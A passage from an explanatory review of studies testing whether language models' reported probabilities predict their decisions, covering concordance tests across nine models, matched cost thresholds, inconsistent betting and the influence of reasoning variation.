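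$$\log \frac{\Pr(a_j = 1\,|\,z)}{\Pr(a_j = 0\,|\,z)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

The positive slope builds monotonicity into the model, so monotonicity itself is not tested. Smolin and Wilder test whether a value of *z* inferred from some responses predicts the other responses in new cases. They measure success with a concordance index, which is the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5.

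The tests covered nine models: Gemma 3 in three sizes (4B, 12B and 27B), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Predicting decisions from probability answers, and probability answers from decisions, gave scores between 0.8 and 0.95 for the highly capable models and much lower scores for weaker ones. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one, or a more flexible relation between *z* and the choices, barely improved the predictions. For the best models, the single numerical report achieved over 90 percent of the above-chance performance of all the other responses together, so a developer may need to ask only one question.

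Smolin and Wilder also tested whether a decision contains information about the true outcome beyond *z*. For the highly capable models, the average violation was less than 5 percent of the outcome's frequency. This test is easier to pass than the one in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, because Smolin and Wilder infer *z* from all 16 responses, including the decision being tested, rather than from one report.

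The matched instructions test the numerical values of the reports, which the sufficiency and monotonicity tests do not. If a model reported the square of the credence that guided its choices, then under an instruction to screen patients above 20 percent, it would switch at a report of 0.04. Smolin and Wilder estimated the value of *z* at which each model switched, on a scale set by its numerical reports. GPT-5.6 Terra switched closest to the stated thresholds. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off and switched at different points for equivalent instructions.

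This is good evidence that the strongest model can use its reported probabilities with costs that someone else supplies, but it is less informative about decisions without stated costs. The prompts asked for reasoning before the answer, so the model could write down a probability and compare it with the threshold. The decision without instructions has no known threshold.

### Why some studies find inconsistent bets

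Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested whether models bet in the direction that their stated beliefs favour. According to the summary in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, even well-calibrated reports did not necessarily lead to consistent actions. This result and the finding that a single belief predicts 16 responses can both be true of the same model, although they seem to conflict.

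Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and declines a bet that gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. The bet has an expected gain of 0.8 points, so the refusal is inconsistent with the report. But if the model accepts such bets exactly when its reported probability is above 0.7, its reports still predict every choice. Smolin and Wilder found this pattern in weaker models, which often required a higher probability to act when the decision was framed as a bet. They note that risk aversion could explain it. The effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

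So an inconsistent bet is evidence against the combination of the reported probability and a utility linear in points, but not necessarily against a stable belief. The trend across models also suggests that results from older models, including the GPT-5 results from the diagnosis tasks, may understate the agreement in newer ones. Only Smolin and Wilder tested the newest models in these studies, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra.

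Each study tests one part of the link between credence, utility and choice by taking another part for granted:

| Study | Link under test | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Yamin and colleagues, diagnosis tests | the report summarises what the model uses, and choices move with it | the utility doesn't depend on the patient's description |
| Yamin and colleagues, fitted costs | self-described costs and reports predict decisions, and costs stay fixed when beliefs change | the reported probability is the operative one |
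| Smolin and Wilder | one belief predicts many responses and matches stated thresholds | choices move with the belief, and numerical reports set its scale |
| Pal and colleagues | bets go in the direction of the reported belief | the stakes are worth the same whether or not the event happens |
| Zhou and Ackerman | utilities from choices also affect effort | the model expects effort to bring about the outcome |

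### Whether the report and the choice come from the same agent

The linking condition requires the credence and the choice to belong to the same agent. With a person, it is usually obvious that they do. But a language model starts each conversation afresh, and if it reasons before answering, chance variations in its reasoning text can lead it to different conclusions about the same patient.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much reported probabilities depend on the reasoning that precedes them, using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per setting, they generated five separate pieces of reasoning and asked for a probability five times after each. About half of the variation in the reports on a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Evidence collected after one piece of reasoning still predicted responses given after another, but evidence collected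 after the same piece generally predicted them better.

Yamin and colleagues ask for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. This prevents one answer from influencing the other, but the two answers may follow different reasoning. Asking for both in one conversation preserves the reasoning, but the conversation then includes the reported probability when the model decides, and the fitted-cost experiments show that this can change the decision. Smolin and Wilder avoid both problems by copying the conversation after the reasoning, then asking for the probability in one copy and the decision in the other.
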